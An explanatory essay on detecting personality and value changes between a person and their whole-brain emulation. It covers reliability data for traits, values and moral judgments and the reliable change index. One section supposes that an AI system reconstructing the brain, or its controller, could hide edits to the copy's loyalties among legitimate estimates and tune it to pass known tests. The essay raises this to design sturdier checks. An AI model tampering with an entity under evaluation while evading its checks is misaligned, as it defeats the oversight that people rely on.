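# Detecting value and personality changes between a person and their emulation

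## What does it mean to say that an emulation differs from the person?

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a particular person's brain into a computer. The emulation would be a running computer model of that brain, built to think and act as that person would. Nobody has made one of a human. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) describe the route they find most foreseeable. Microscopes scan the brain tissue finely enough to show single nerve cells (neurons) and the junctions between them (synapses). Software then reconstructs a three-dimensional wiring map, or connectome, from the images. Modellers give every cell and connection its electrical properties and run the model on a computer, with a virtual or robotic body through which it can sense and act. The original is the biological person whose brain was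 scanned.

"Emulation" has a stricter meaning than "simulation". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could copy the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none. Sounding like the person is therefore weak evidence that a copy is an emulation.

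At the end of 2026, human emulation is far off. Zanichelli and colleagues list complete wiring maps only for small animals such as worms and fruit flies. The largest mapped human sample is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, in which proofreaders have fully checked 104 of some 16,000 cells. Max Schons, who led their project, wrote in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that a human brain will likely run on a computer within the next few decades, but not the next few years.

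Some announcements have overstated progress toward emulation. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed to have emulated a fruit fly by connecting a model of its brain to a simulated body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. In September researchers published a map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons (Live Science, *New map of a male fly central nervous system*), and hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how such demonstrations work and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring map gives the number of connections between cells, but not the connections' exact strength and delay or the cells' electrical properties. The simplest fly model gives every neuron identical properties and scales every connection by one constant,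 which its makers found by trial and error. This works up to a point in flies, whose brains are much alike and whose wiring determines most of their behavior. Learning shapes the mammalian cortex far more, so much of what distinguishes one person from another presumably lies in the quantities that the map omits.

### What remains to compare with

The question here is whether an emulation has the same character as the original person, meaning the same traits and values. This is separate from the philosophical questions of whether the emulation would be conscious and whether it would be numerically the same person, meaning the same individual and not just someone exactly similar. Two prints of a photograph, for example, are exactly similar but not numerically the same. Linssen and Koene set both philosophical questions aside. Zanichelli and colleagues leave out consciousness and also the preservation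 of personality. Someone who believes that no emulation could be conscious, or that the original dies, can still ask whether the emulation has the same character, and has good reason to if it is going to run the original's company.

Nobody can test the original and the emulation side by side, because mapping a brain down to its synapses destroys it. Technicians fix the tissue chemically after death, remove it and cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick. Comparisons therefore depend on the baseline, which is everything that anyone measured or recorded about the original before the scan. If someone later doubts that the emulation is as generous as the original, and nobody measured the original's generosity, no experiment can fill the gap. The baseline also has to include repeated measurements, because nobody can find out afterwards how much the original's answers varied from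 one month to the next. Friends and relatives can still describe the original, but only from memory, and talking to the emulation may change what they remember.

Scanning living people avoids destroying the brain, but at present it captures less detail. The Stanford Digital Brain Project plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The model would combine data from all of these people and would not be an emulation of any one of them, despite the phrase "digital twin". Functional MRI, one of the project's two imaging methods, also does not resolve single neurons.

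### Traits and values

A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way. Most personality research uses the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a proneness to worry and low mood). The HEXACO model, developed by the psychologists Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee, has six factors. It adds honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness and a lack of greed, and it draws the line between agreeableness and emotionality, its rough counterpart to neuroticism, in a different place. Honesty-humility is clearly relevant where somebody may have tampered with an emulation, because people who score low on it are more willing to deceive and exploit others. In both models a person receives a score on each dimension, usually from a questionnaire.

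A value is a lasting goal or standard by which a person ranks what matters. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguished ten basic values and arranged them in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people close to one) and universalism (care for everyone, and for nature). Neighbouring values tend to go together and opposite ones conflict, so someone who ranks power very high will usually rank universalism low. Nearly everybody approves of most of the ten to some degree, so people's values differ mainly in how they rank them.

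Personality traits and values correlate (open people tend to prize self-direction), but loosely enough that a person's values can change while her traits stay the same. Suppose a tax lawyer is orderly, reserved and hard to upset, and has put achievement and power first for twenty years. After her brother dies in an understaffed hospital, she leaves her firm within a year to work for a patients' charity. She still answers letters the day they arrive, leaves parties early and stays calm in disputes. Her Big Five scores could be unchanged, even though she now ranks benevolence and universalism above achievement and power. If her brain were scanned after this change and the emulation had her old ranking, its values would differ from hers. It would still match her on a personality questionnaire, and her family might find its manner exactly right.

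### Four sources of a difference

An emulation's scores may differ from the baseline because of ordinary variability, a reaction to new circumstances, an accidental error or a deliberate alteration.

Ordinary variability is the difference that would appear between two measurements of the same person without any copying. People misread questions, have bad days and change their minds. A difference between the emulation and the person's baseline is therefore informative only to the extent that it exceeds the difference she would have shown if she had been measured again herself.

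Even a perfect copy can change in reaction to new circumstances. Linssen and Koene think it reasonable to expect that a person's personality, needs, desires and goals would all shift once she has left her biological body. A woman who learns that her body is dead and that she runs on rented hardware has reason to become anxious, or to lose interest in food and become interested in the electricity supply. The original would presumably have reacted in the same way, so the change is consistent with her character.

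Accidental errors can enter at every stage. Linssen and Koene cite a reconstruction of a fruit fly larva's brain, where manual checks suggested that the software had missed some connections. They argue that such omissions in a person could erase or distort memories, much as amnesia does. Running the model also introduces errors. The computer advances the simulation in small time steps, and if the steps are too long, neurons fire in artificial synchrony. Some error is certain, because greater precision costs money and every builder will stop somewhere. Nobody knows what a given error would do to someone's character.

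In a deliberate alteration, somebody edits the emulation, for example to make it more obedient or kinder to a particular heir. Errors and deliberate alterations together make up introduced change, which a test of the copy has to find. A broad set of tests has a fair chance of catching an error, because nobody chooses where errors occur. Alterations can be harder to detect, because an editor who knows the tests could leave every measured response unchanged and could also make the emulation sincerely declare that nothing about it has changed.

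The scale of the work makes this less remote than it might sound, even though the editor would have to know which of many billions of connections to touch. By Mineault's account, people spent 33 person-years proofreading the first version of the connectome of the female fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons. At that rate per neuron, the human brain's 86 billion neurons (the figure in *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*) would take some 20 million person-years, and large mammalian neurons are harder to trace. Software will have to do nearly all of this work. The three-dimensional reconstruction of the male fly's brain already depended almost entirely on AI, according to International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. Michal Januszewski of Google Research explained that a generative model makes the tissue look as if there were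 no seams between the cut blocks.

That is sensible engineering, and there is no sign that it distorted the fly map. In a human emulation, it would mean that an AI system had filled in parts of the person that no human had checked against the tissue. The same system would probably also estimate the connection strengths and cell properties missing from the scan. If the system, or whoever controlled it, wanted the copy to have slightly different loyalties, the edit would be among billions of legitimate estimates, and no human could find it by inspection.

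There is also an obvious motive for tampering with an emulation, since people may trust it because they trusted the original. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, examines the hope that emulations could multiply trusted human thinking during a critical period of AI development. Linssen and Koene also expect attacks from outside, such as a blackmail virus that torments the emulated person until someone pays, and they doubt that anyone will ever achieve full security. These sources don't establish how likely tampering is. Nobody has shown that editing a brain model can rewrite a person's values and leave the rest intact, and it may turn out to be very hard. But a check that assumes honest builders would be useless if the builders themselves tampered with the emulation, which is when a check matters most.

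### Testing for a difference

A test is useful only if it is reliable and valid. Reliability means that the result does not depend on who gives the test, when, or in which version. Testers can check it by giving the same people the test twice, or by splitting the test into halves, and comparing the scores. Validity is the extent to which a test measures what it claims to measure. For example, a questionnaire on honesty could give the same score every month but mainly measure how honest people want to appear.

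For emulations, validity is the more doubtful of the two. Linssen and Koene mention that test norms are likely to mislead when applied to people from a different culture than the one where psychologists collected them. An emulation would differ from the norm group more than any foreigner does, and a question about sleeping badly or enjoying crowds may no longer mean what it meant to the original person.

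Even a good test can flag a faithful emulation as changed (a false alarm) or fail to detect a change in an altered one (a miss). Lowering the difference that a given test tolerates reduces misses but increases false alarms. Adding more tests does not remove the problem, because each one is another chance for a false alarm. If each of 20 independent tests wrongly flags a faithful emulation 5 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Both errors are serious. After a false alarm, an operator might "repair" or switch off a faithful copy, and after a miss, something like a stranger acts in the original's name.

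Linssen and Koene propose to judge emulations by a large battery of such tests. They define fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics correspond to the real person's, and they would measure it by comparing the two profiles of scores. Some of the tests measure how often neurons fire, how the intervals between firings are distributed, and how strongly cells synchronise. Others measure behaviour, and include mazes, planning puzzles, vocabulary tests, memory tasks, aptitude tests in the person's own profession, and questions about specific personal memories. The emulation should match the person's scores rather than score highly, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

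According to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026), Eon Systems' chief executive, Michael Andregg, claimed a behavioural accuracy of 91 per cent for the company's emulated fly, but a neuroscientist consulted by The Verge found the company's blog post insufficient to support its claims. Such a percentage means little until someone states which behaviours it covers and how closely one real fly matches another.

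Linssen and Koene designed their battery to help builders decide where they can economize, so most of its tests measure abilities. An emulation of the tax lawyer that had her old ranking of values could still solve the mazes and remember her brother's death, and would lose few points. Linssen and Koene mention personality tests mainly to warn that the shock of being uploaded will confound them, and they therefore suggest testing straight after the upload. Their battery has also never been tried, because no human emulation exists. A battery for detecting changes of character would need to focus on traits and values.

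They concede that even a comprehensive battery is "necessary, but not sufficient" for assessing fidelity. No canonical set of tests exists, it is unclear which tests overlap or what is missing, and nobody knows which scores are good enough. If anything, this understates the problem of deliberate alteration, because a builder who has seen the battery can preserve exactly what it measures. A partial remedy is to withhold some of the baseline record from the builders so that they cannot fit the emulation to it. Passing the battery may not be necessary either. A faithful emulation might fail a personality test because the original person took it during a bad week, or because waking up inside a computer has upset the emulation. Failure is evidence of an introduced change only after evaluators have allowed for both possibilities.

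## How much do a person's own personality and values vary between measurements?

A person's scores vary between measurements partly because of transient error, which comes from passing conditions such as mood or tiredness, and partly because of real change, which takes time. Psychologists try to separate the two by choosing the interval between measurements. Few people's characters change within two weeks, so a comparison over that interval mainly shows how dependable the measurement is. A comparison over ten years also reflects stability, meaning how much people really stay the same, so low agreement between the scores could come from an undependable measurement or from real change.

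The usual statistic is test-retest reliability, the correlation between the scores of the same people on the same test taken twice, typically about two weeks apart. It equals 1 if everyone has the same relative position both times, and 0 if the first scores don't help predict the second. The correlation depends only on relative position, so it would still be 1 if everyone in the group grew calmer by the same amount. Anyone comparing an emulation with a baseline from years earlier therefore also needs to know how people change on average.

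Two weeks between tests is a compromise, because after a day people may remember their answers and repeat them, and after a year they may have changed. The exact interval seems to matter little. *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100* (Henry, Thielmann and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research that found Big Five scores about as consistent over two months as over two weeks. For single questions, the median correlation fell only from .70 over one day to .63 over four weeks. Henry and colleagues accept that no known interval cleanly separates unreliability from true change, and that perhaps none exists.

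### Traits

Henry and colleagues gave the 100-question HEXACO inventory twice to 416 people, on average 13 days apart. It scores six broad traits (domains) and 25 narrower ones (facets), such as sincerity and prudence, with four questions per facet. The median reliability was .88 for domains, .81 for facets and .65 for single questions. The reliability of the honesty-humility domain was .89, but that of its sincerity facet was only .75. The lowest reliability for a single question was .39. Broad scores are more reliable because they average many answers, so errors in individual answers, such as those from misreading a question, often cancel out.

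A careful original might answer slightly more consistently than these participants did, since fewer than a quarter of them were native English speakers, and the native speakers were more consistent. On the other hand, the researchers excluded seven people whose two sets of answers hardly resembled each other, and an evaluator with only one original can't do that.

Henry and colleagues also cite studies with longer intervals, which suggest that trait scores lose their predictive value slowly:

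| Interval | People | Domains | Facets | Single questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days | 416 | .88 | .81 | .65 |
| 7 months | 188 | .85 | – | .56 |
| 2 years | 214 | .74 to .80 | .69 | – |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The seven-month study used a 200-question version, which makes its domain figure look better, and the two-year study covered only honesty-humility, agreeableness and conscientiousness.

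Other questionnaires can have much lower retest reliability. *Measurement error in "big five factors" personality assessment* (2000), a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results), averaged 848 retest coefficients for Big Five scales and found means from .69 for agreeableness to .76 for extraversion. Individual coefficients varied widely around those means, but the choice of trait made little difference. We therefore can't assume that the HEXACO's .88 applies to other tests.

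Researchers also can't measure dependability in a single session. They often report a scale's internal consistency, which reflects how well its questions agree with one another on one occasion, because it needs no second session. But internal consistency was a poor guide to dependability in the HEXACO data. The questions about unconventionality agreed rather badly (.54), yet people's scores on that facet stayed quite stable over 13 days (.78). People's self-descriptions also tended to match descriptions by others who knew them more closely on facets with high retest reliability, while internal consistency had almost no relation to that match.

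How much of the slow decline in the table is real change? Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, addressed this with a model of retest correlations pooled from longitudinal studies. It divides the differences between people's scores into a stable part, a part that changes over time, and an unreliable part. In models of this type the correlation after t years is

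r(t) = R × (S + C × aᵗ)

where R is the reliability of the measure, S and C are the stable and changing shares of the reliable part (together they make 1), and a is the correlation of the changing part with itself a year later. For personality traits Anusic and Schimmack put S at 83 per cent and C at 17 per cent. As t grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the correlation levels off at R × S. Taking R as .88 from the HEXACO study gives a floor of about .73. This is rough, since the two numbers come from different questionnaires, but the two-year correlations of .74 to .80 fit it well enough. If it is roughly right, a trait baseline loses some of its value in the first few years and little after that.

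Happiness would make a poor baseline. The changing share was 42 to 56 per cent for life satisfaction, self-esteem and affect (how good or bad people generally feel). Affect was also the hardest to measure reliably, because people's mood on the day influences their answers. An emulation would also have new reasons to feel better or worse.

The original's age affects trait stability mainly when they are young. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis with retest data from 178,503 people, found that trait stability rises through early life and levels off in young adulthood, with little sign of a further increase after 25. Anusic and Schimmack had reported that stability increases with age, and the two analyses may disagree about older adults. Either way, a baseline from age 17 is a weak guide to someone scanned at 40. Average trait levels also change with age. Emotional stability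 rises consistently across the life span, so an emulation somewhat calmer than a baseline from twenty years earlier differs from it in the direction people normally change.

### Values

Values look much less steady than traits. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people who answered the same value questions in seven waves between 2008 and 2020. For nine of Schwartz's values, the rank-order correlation averaged .53 between neighbouring waves, one to three years apart, and .44 over the full twelve years. If anything, these figures overstate stability, because the sample includes only people who answered every wave, about a quarter of those who started.

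Much of the gap in stability between values and traits comes from the questionnaire, not from values drifting faster. The panel did not use one of Schwartz's own instruments, so Leijen and colleagues had to assemble his values from an older list by the psychologist Milton Rokeach, with one to six items per value. Power was measured by the single item "social recognition" and stimulation by "an exciting life". For comparison, single HEXACO questions had an average retest correlation of only .56 after seven months.

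The usual correction for short scales divides a correlation by the reliability of the scale. If the panel's internal consistencies (.62 to .78) are used as the reliabilities, the average correlation for the seven values measured with more than one item rises from .54 to about .78 between neighbouring waves, and from .45 to about .65 over twelve years. By this estimate, short scales explain roughly half of the shortfall from a perfect correlation between neighbouring waves. The estimate could be too high or too low, because internal consistency underestimates reliability when a scale's questions are varied and overestimates it when a mood affects all the answers in one sitting.

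Values correlated at .53 between waves one year apart and also between waves three years apart. If people's values were shifting quickly, the correlation should have been clearly lower over the longer gap. Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation must therefore arise within a year, and measurement error is the most likely cause. Error that is equally large in every wave lowers all the correlations by the same factor, so it cancels when one is divided by another. Dividing the twelve-year correlation of .44 by .53 gives .83, an estimate of how well people's relative positions held over the rest of the twelve years. This calculation treats any value change that comes and goes within a year as error.

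With a better instrument and a shorter interval, the correlations for values are close to those for traits. Vecchione (2022), in *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, had 187 people compare themselves with 21 short portraits of other people's aims, in July 2020 and again about 100 days later. The correlations between the two occasions for four broad groups of values were .71 for self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism), .73 for openness to change, .77 for conservation (security, conformity and tradition) and .78 for self-enhancement (achievement and power). The conservation questions had an internal consistency of only .52. The usual correction for measurement error would divide .77 by .52, giving an impossible correlation well above 1, so this correction can be badly inaccurate.

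Some of what remained in Vecchione's study was real change. None of the four groups changed on average, although Italy went from a quiet summer to the peak of a second wave of infections. But individuals differed in how much they changed, and those whose finances had worsened tended to attach more importance to conservation values. A baseline should therefore include a record of events in the original's life at each testing, or nobody can later tell whether a shift was noise or a response to an event such as losing a job.

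In two German panels, all the values changed on average up to about age 40, though more slowly than in youth (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023, *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*). One panel followed 1,209 highly educated peace activists for 18 years, and the other drew on 19,566 members of the general population over 26 years. Self-transcendence and conservation became more important, and self-enhancement became less important. These are changes in averages, so people's positions relative to one another could have stayed the same. In the Dutch panel, those positions seem to shift more among the young, with a twelve-year correlation of .34 among Millennials and .47 among Baby-boomers. Smallenbroek and colleagues also mention an Australian study in which two-year correlations ranged from .58 for self-direction down to .26 for power.

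The most relevant figure for judging one emulation is the stability of a single person's ordering of values. Leijen and colleagues correlated each participant's ordering in 2008 with their ordering in 2020. The median correlation was .70, but a quarter of the people scored below .47, and one scored −.97, an almost complete reversal. Values that a person holds about equally easily swap places when the scales are this short. Still, these differences occurred in people who had never been scanned, so a mismatch with a ranking made twelve years earlier is weak evidence against an emulation.

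A better way of asking people about their values makes their answers considerably more consistent. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, asked people about ten of Schwartz's values twice within minutes, too soon for anyone's values to have changed. About a hundred people dragged the ten values into order. Another hundred used best-worst scaling, in which they saw eleven overlapping sets of five or six values and picked the most and least important in each. A value's score is the number of times the person picked it as most important minus the number of times they picked it as least important, divided by six, the number of sets it appeared in.

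Liang and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of value pairs that kept their order minus the share that switched. Tau was .47 for ranking and .69 for best-worst scaling. It is usually lower than an ordinary correlation on the same data, so these figures cannot be compared directly with correlations. The middle ranks changed most. The value in sixth place changed for 81 per cent of people, compared with 54 per cent for the value in first place. Best-worst scaling does not force people to order values they are indifferent between, and it collects more answers. It took 8.6 minutes on average, compared with 4.6 for ranking, but the extra time would matter little to somebody preparing to be scanned.

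Wording mattered even more than method. Some participants saw abstract labels such as "benevolence" in one round and examples such as "helpful, honest, forgiving" in the other. Their agreement between rounds was .41 for best-worst scaling and .31 for ranking, compared with .82 and .55 when the labels stayed the same. If an evaluator modernised or translated the baseline questions before giving them to the emulation, its values could appear to have changed a lot because of the new wording.

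### Moral judgments

People's judgments about particular cases, which might seem a more direct test of character than ratings of abstract values, can change within about a week. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave participants six dilemmas in which somebody can save five people by causing the death of one. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it, then rated the same dilemmas 6 to 8 days later with the characters' names changed. Among 288 people, the correlation between the first and second ratings averaged .66. About 49 per cent of the ratings changed, and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. Those reversals averaged 3.6 points, and slightly more than half of the participants made at least one.

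The correlation of .66 for a single dilemma is almost exactly the same as for a single HEXACO question over two weeks. The instability may come from relying on single answers and have little to do with morality. Averaging over several dilemmas should help, but in an earlier study cited by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, Helzer and colleagues averaged yes-or-no answers over five dilemmas and still got .66. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks about general principles of harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, had retest correlations of .68 to .82 in its developers' study and .46 to .75 in a later one.

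To check whether people had thought about the dilemmas and changed their minds, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third round. A judgment revised for good reasons should last, but people who had shifted on a dilemma between the first two rounds were more likely than others to shift on it again. Open-mindedness and reflectiveness did not clearly predict who changed. Participants who reported changing their minds after thought or discussion accounted for only about 17 per cent of the shifts. Most of the shifts were therefore probably not reasoned, though some may be due to participants answering the online surveys inattentively.

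Two studies of kidney allocation measured this variation in more detail by repeating the same cases many times. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life to be gained, dependents and time on the waiting list. The studies recruited 30 and 82 people for up to ten sessions in two weeks, but the results include only the 19 and 52 who gave at least half of the 600 answers. Six cases recurred in every session. Stability was the share of a person's answers to a repeated case that matched their more frequent choice, so the minimum is 50 per cent.

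People's choices were about 99 per cent stable where almost everyone agreed on the right patient. On cases meant to be controversial, stability was 90 to 95 per cent in the smaller study and 86 to 88 per cent in the larger, where only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six cases. Haste does not seem to explain the instability, because on the controversial cases people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. Choices were least stable where the patients scored nearly equal by the person's own apparent priorities.

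Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. An evaluator of an emulation would do something similar. In the larger study, predictions from two sessions of the same person matched in about 80 per cent of cases, compared with 73 per cent for two different people. This somewhat understates how distinctive people are, because the models of different people drew on all their sessions and so had more data. Some of the disagreement comes from the method, since even simulated participants who followed one fixed rule without error reached only 89 per cent. Even so, a single session of sixty choices would hardly distinguish the original from a stranger.

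Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Among 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated case changed 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on its difficulty. They also distinguished unstable answers from unstable priorities. Someone can weigh the features of a case the same way every time and still waver on close calls, and 55 people showed roughly this pattern. Another 153 had both unstable answers and unstable priorities, and the weight they gave each feature shifted considerably between sessions.

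People with steadier answers tended to simplify their judgments, relying more and more on whichever feature mattered most to them. This could be moral change, if making repeated choices helped them discover what they thought, or it could equally be fatigue. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. If the original person simplified her judgments during the baseline sessions and nobody recorded why, an evaluator will not know whether the emulation should match her early or late answers.

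### Choosing measures and intervals

Broad trait scores from a long questionnaire are steady enough to serve as a baseline. The original should take the questionnaire at least twice, about two weeks apart and close to the scan. Older scores remain useful if she was past her mid-twenties when she took the test. Facets need a wider margin, and single questions are too erratic to use alone. (How wide the margin should be depends on the spread of scores as well as the reliability.)

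Values can also serve as a baseline, if they are measured with a better method than most panels have used. Best-worst scaling with fixed wording looks like the best choice. Liang and colleagues' figures cover retests only minutes apart, but repeating the test after two weeks would show how consistent a particular person's results are. Evaluators should give more weight to the values at the top and bottom of the list than to those in the middle. A value baseline probably needs renewing every year or two, and sooner for someone under 40 or after a major event. The tax lawyer who reordered her values within a year of her brother's death would need a new value baseline, though her old trait scores would still be usable.

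A single answer to a moral question is almost useless as a baseline. The original would have to judge each case many times over several weeks, giving her reasons, and the baseline would record how often she chose each way. If she favoured one patient six times out of ten, an emulation that chose that patient every time would differ from her, even though it always gave her usual answer. People answer most consistently in cases where nearly everyone agrees, so matching her answers there is weak evidence that the emulation is hers. The most useful cases would be those where she answers consistently and many other people disagree with her, and finding them would take a large pool of trial questions.

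These figures all come from living people, so they apply directly to the original person and to the quality of the baseline. They do not show how much an emulation would vary from week to week, so evaluators would have to test it repeatedly too. Evaluators who went by calendar dates could also underestimate how much its values would change in the ordinary way, because an emulation that ran ten times as fast as a brain would live through ten years in one.

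## How large must a difference be to count as a change in one person?

Retest correlations describe groups, but anyone judging an emulation must compare one person's scores with one emulation's. Psychotherapists face a similar problem when judging whether a particular patient has improved. Their usual tool is the reliable change index, which divides the patient's change in score by the spread of changes that measurement error alone would produce. *Clinical Significance* (Jacobson and Truax, 1991) set out the version that most researchers now use.

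### The index and its threshold

Every score consists of a true score plus some random error. The typical size of the error on one test is

SE = s√(1 − r)

where s is the standard deviation of scores in a comparison group (roughly, how far a typical person lies from the group's average) and r is the test-retest reliability. A change in score contains the errors of two tests, so its typical error is larger:

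S_diff = √(2 × SE²)

The index divides the change from the first score, x₁, to the second, x₂, by this amount:

RC = (x₂ − x₁) / S_diff

If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, only 5 per cent of people who have not changed will have an RC above 1.96 or below −1.96. By convention, an RC outside that range counts as a reliable change.

Jacobson and Truax give the example of a hypothetical patient whose score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 on a test with a standard deviation of 7.5 and a reliability of .80. The standard error of measurement is 7.5 × √0.20 = 3.35, and the standard error of the difference between two scores is 4.74. The reliable change index is therefore 15 / 4.74 = 3.16, so measurement error alone is very unlikely to explain the rise. A reliable change may still be too small to matter. People with the disorder average 40 and healthy people average 60, so the patient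 has reliably improved but is still just below the halfway point of 50.

For an emulation, x₁ is the baseline score and x₂ is the emulation's score. One of the broad HEXACO traits has a reliability of .88, which gives an S_diff of 0.49 standard deviations and a threshold of 0.96. An emulation of someone with average honesty-humility would have to score above about 83 per cent of the population before the difference counted as a reliable increase. If copying had shifted the trait by half a standard deviation, testing the person and the emulation once each would detect the shift only about 18 per cent of the time.

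| Measure (reliability) | Sessions on each side | Threshold | Chance of detecting a shift of 0.5 | Chance of detecting a shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad trait (.88) | 1 | 0.96 | 18% | 53% |
| Facet (.81) | 1 | 1.21 | 13% | 37% |
| Single question (.65) | 1 | 1.64 | 9% | 22% |
| Broad trait (.88) | 4 | 0.48 | 53% | 98% |
| Facet (.81) | 4 | 0.60 | 37% | 90% |

Thresholds and shifts are in standard deviations, and the calculations assume normal, independent errors. A change in values must be larger than a change in broad traits to be detected. Vecchione's correlations of .71 to .78 over about 100 days give thresholds of 1.3 to 1.5. Suppose the tax lawyer's concern for others had risen by one standard deviation after her brother's death, and her emulation lacked that rise. If she and her emulation each answered one questionnaire, the results would reveal the difference about a quarter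 of the time.

In *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index*, McAleavey (2021) mainly criticises this insensitivity and considers the index the best available method in only a few situations. A supplement to his article (2023) adds that the changes it detects look too large. If someone's true score changes by exactly one S_diff, RC passes 1.96 only 17 per cent of the time, and in those cases the observed change is on average 2.5 times the real one, because a change of this size passes the threshold only when measurement error inflates it. For a broad HEXACO trait, a real shift of about half a standard deviation would therefore look like one of about 1.2 standard deviations if detected. The next test would probably show a smaller difference, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the emulation was recovering.

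A lower threshold misses fewer changes but raises more false alarms. According to *Significant individual change should be used as a lower bound*, researchers who don't need 95 per cent confidence can use a threshold of 1.65 or even 0.994. With 0.994, testing the person and the emulation once each would detect a shift of half a standard deviation in a broad trait 53 per cent of the time, but would also flag 32 per cent of faithful emulations.

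### Repeating the test

Averaging several sessions reduces the error without raising the rate of false alarms. With m baseline sessions and n sessions with the emulation, and independent errors,

S_diff = s√((1 − r)(1/m + 1/n))

Testing the person and the emulation in four sessions each, rather than one, halves the difference needed to count as a change. An evaluator needs eight sessions with each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of half a standard deviation in a broad trait.

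*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) makes this kind of adjustment. It compares people's empathy in one conversation before training with their average over two conversations afterwards, and reduces the standard error to account for the averaging. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) applies the same logic to new versions of an AI model, treating each test question as a patient and repeated answers to it as measurement occasions.

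Evaluators can test an emulation as often as they like, as they can the AI model, but they cannot test the original person again. With a single baseline session, the threshold for a broad trait cannot fall below 0.68 standard deviations, however many times the emulation is tested. Two baseline sessions with unlimited testing of the emulation give the same precision as four sessions each for the original and the emulation. An extra session before the scan is therefore worth much more than one after it.

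The sessions also have to be far enough apart for their errors to be independent. If a person filled in four questionnaires during one miserable week, the same low mood would affect all four, and averaging them would not remove it. Similarly, if evaluators restart the emulation from the same saved state each time, its mood at that moment will affect every answer.

### Estimating the error

The formula needs a reliability coefficient, and researchers disagree about which kind to use. Jacobson and Truax recommended test-retest reliability, but many later users substituted internal consistency. The web page *Reliable and Clinically Significant Change (RCSC)* defends the substitution, arguing that real changes between the sessions also affect a retest correlation. Internal consistency is usually higher, so using it usually lowers the threshold, and more changes count as reliable.

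For an emulation, test-retest reliability is clearly a better basis for the threshold than internal consistency, because the threshold should allow for the original's moods and small fluctuations. If a test has a true retest correlation of .80 and an evaluator instead enters an internal consistency of .90, the false-alarm rate rises from 5 to about 17 per cent. Occasionally internal consistency is the lower figure, which makes the threshold too high. For the HEXACO's unconventionality facet, internal consistency (.54) would give a threshold of 1.88 standard deviations, compared with 1.30 from the retest correlation (.78).

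*Comparison of false positive and false negative rates of two indices* (2023) reports that the reliable change index flagged between 9.2 and 30.3 per cent of simulated people who had not changed, when the researchers expected about 5 per cent. These rates are less alarming than they look, because the researchers counted changes beyond 1.65 in either direction, a rule that should flag 10 per cent. They also estimated reliability from internal consistency, and they acknowledge that earlier simulations using the retest correlation found acceptable rates. The Hageman-Arrindell index, which they prefer, gave fewer false positives. But it can't yet be used for emulations, because it requires the average change and the reliability of change scores in a group that has gone through the same treatment, and no group of emulated people exists.

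Evans (2025), in *Modelling the CTT RCI (Reliable Change Index)*, argues against borrowing a threshold from another dataset, because the index is a rule that depends on the standard deviation of the scores being analysed and does not estimate a fixed property of the test. He simulated people who had not changed, using a test with a reliability of .80, and then rescaled their scores. The original threshold flagged fewer than 1 per cent of them as changed when he multiplied the scores by 0.7, and about 16 per cent when he multiplied by 1.42. Recalculating the threshold from each sample's own standard deviation restored the expected 5 per cent.

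Another of his simulations shows that a local standard deviation can also be misleading. Evans removed the people whose first scores were in the lowest quarter or the highest tenth. Thresholds based on the remaining people's standard deviation flagged 28 per cent of them, while the original threshold flagged about 4 per cent. Removing the extremes had narrowed the differences between people but left the errors as large as before, and the calculation still assumed a reliability of .80. So the standard deviation and the reliability must come from the same group, and that group's errors must be about the same size as the original group's. Local estimates also contain sampling error, so the criterion for a reliable change varies from study to study, as the preprint *Improving the Reliability of the Reliable Change Index* points out.

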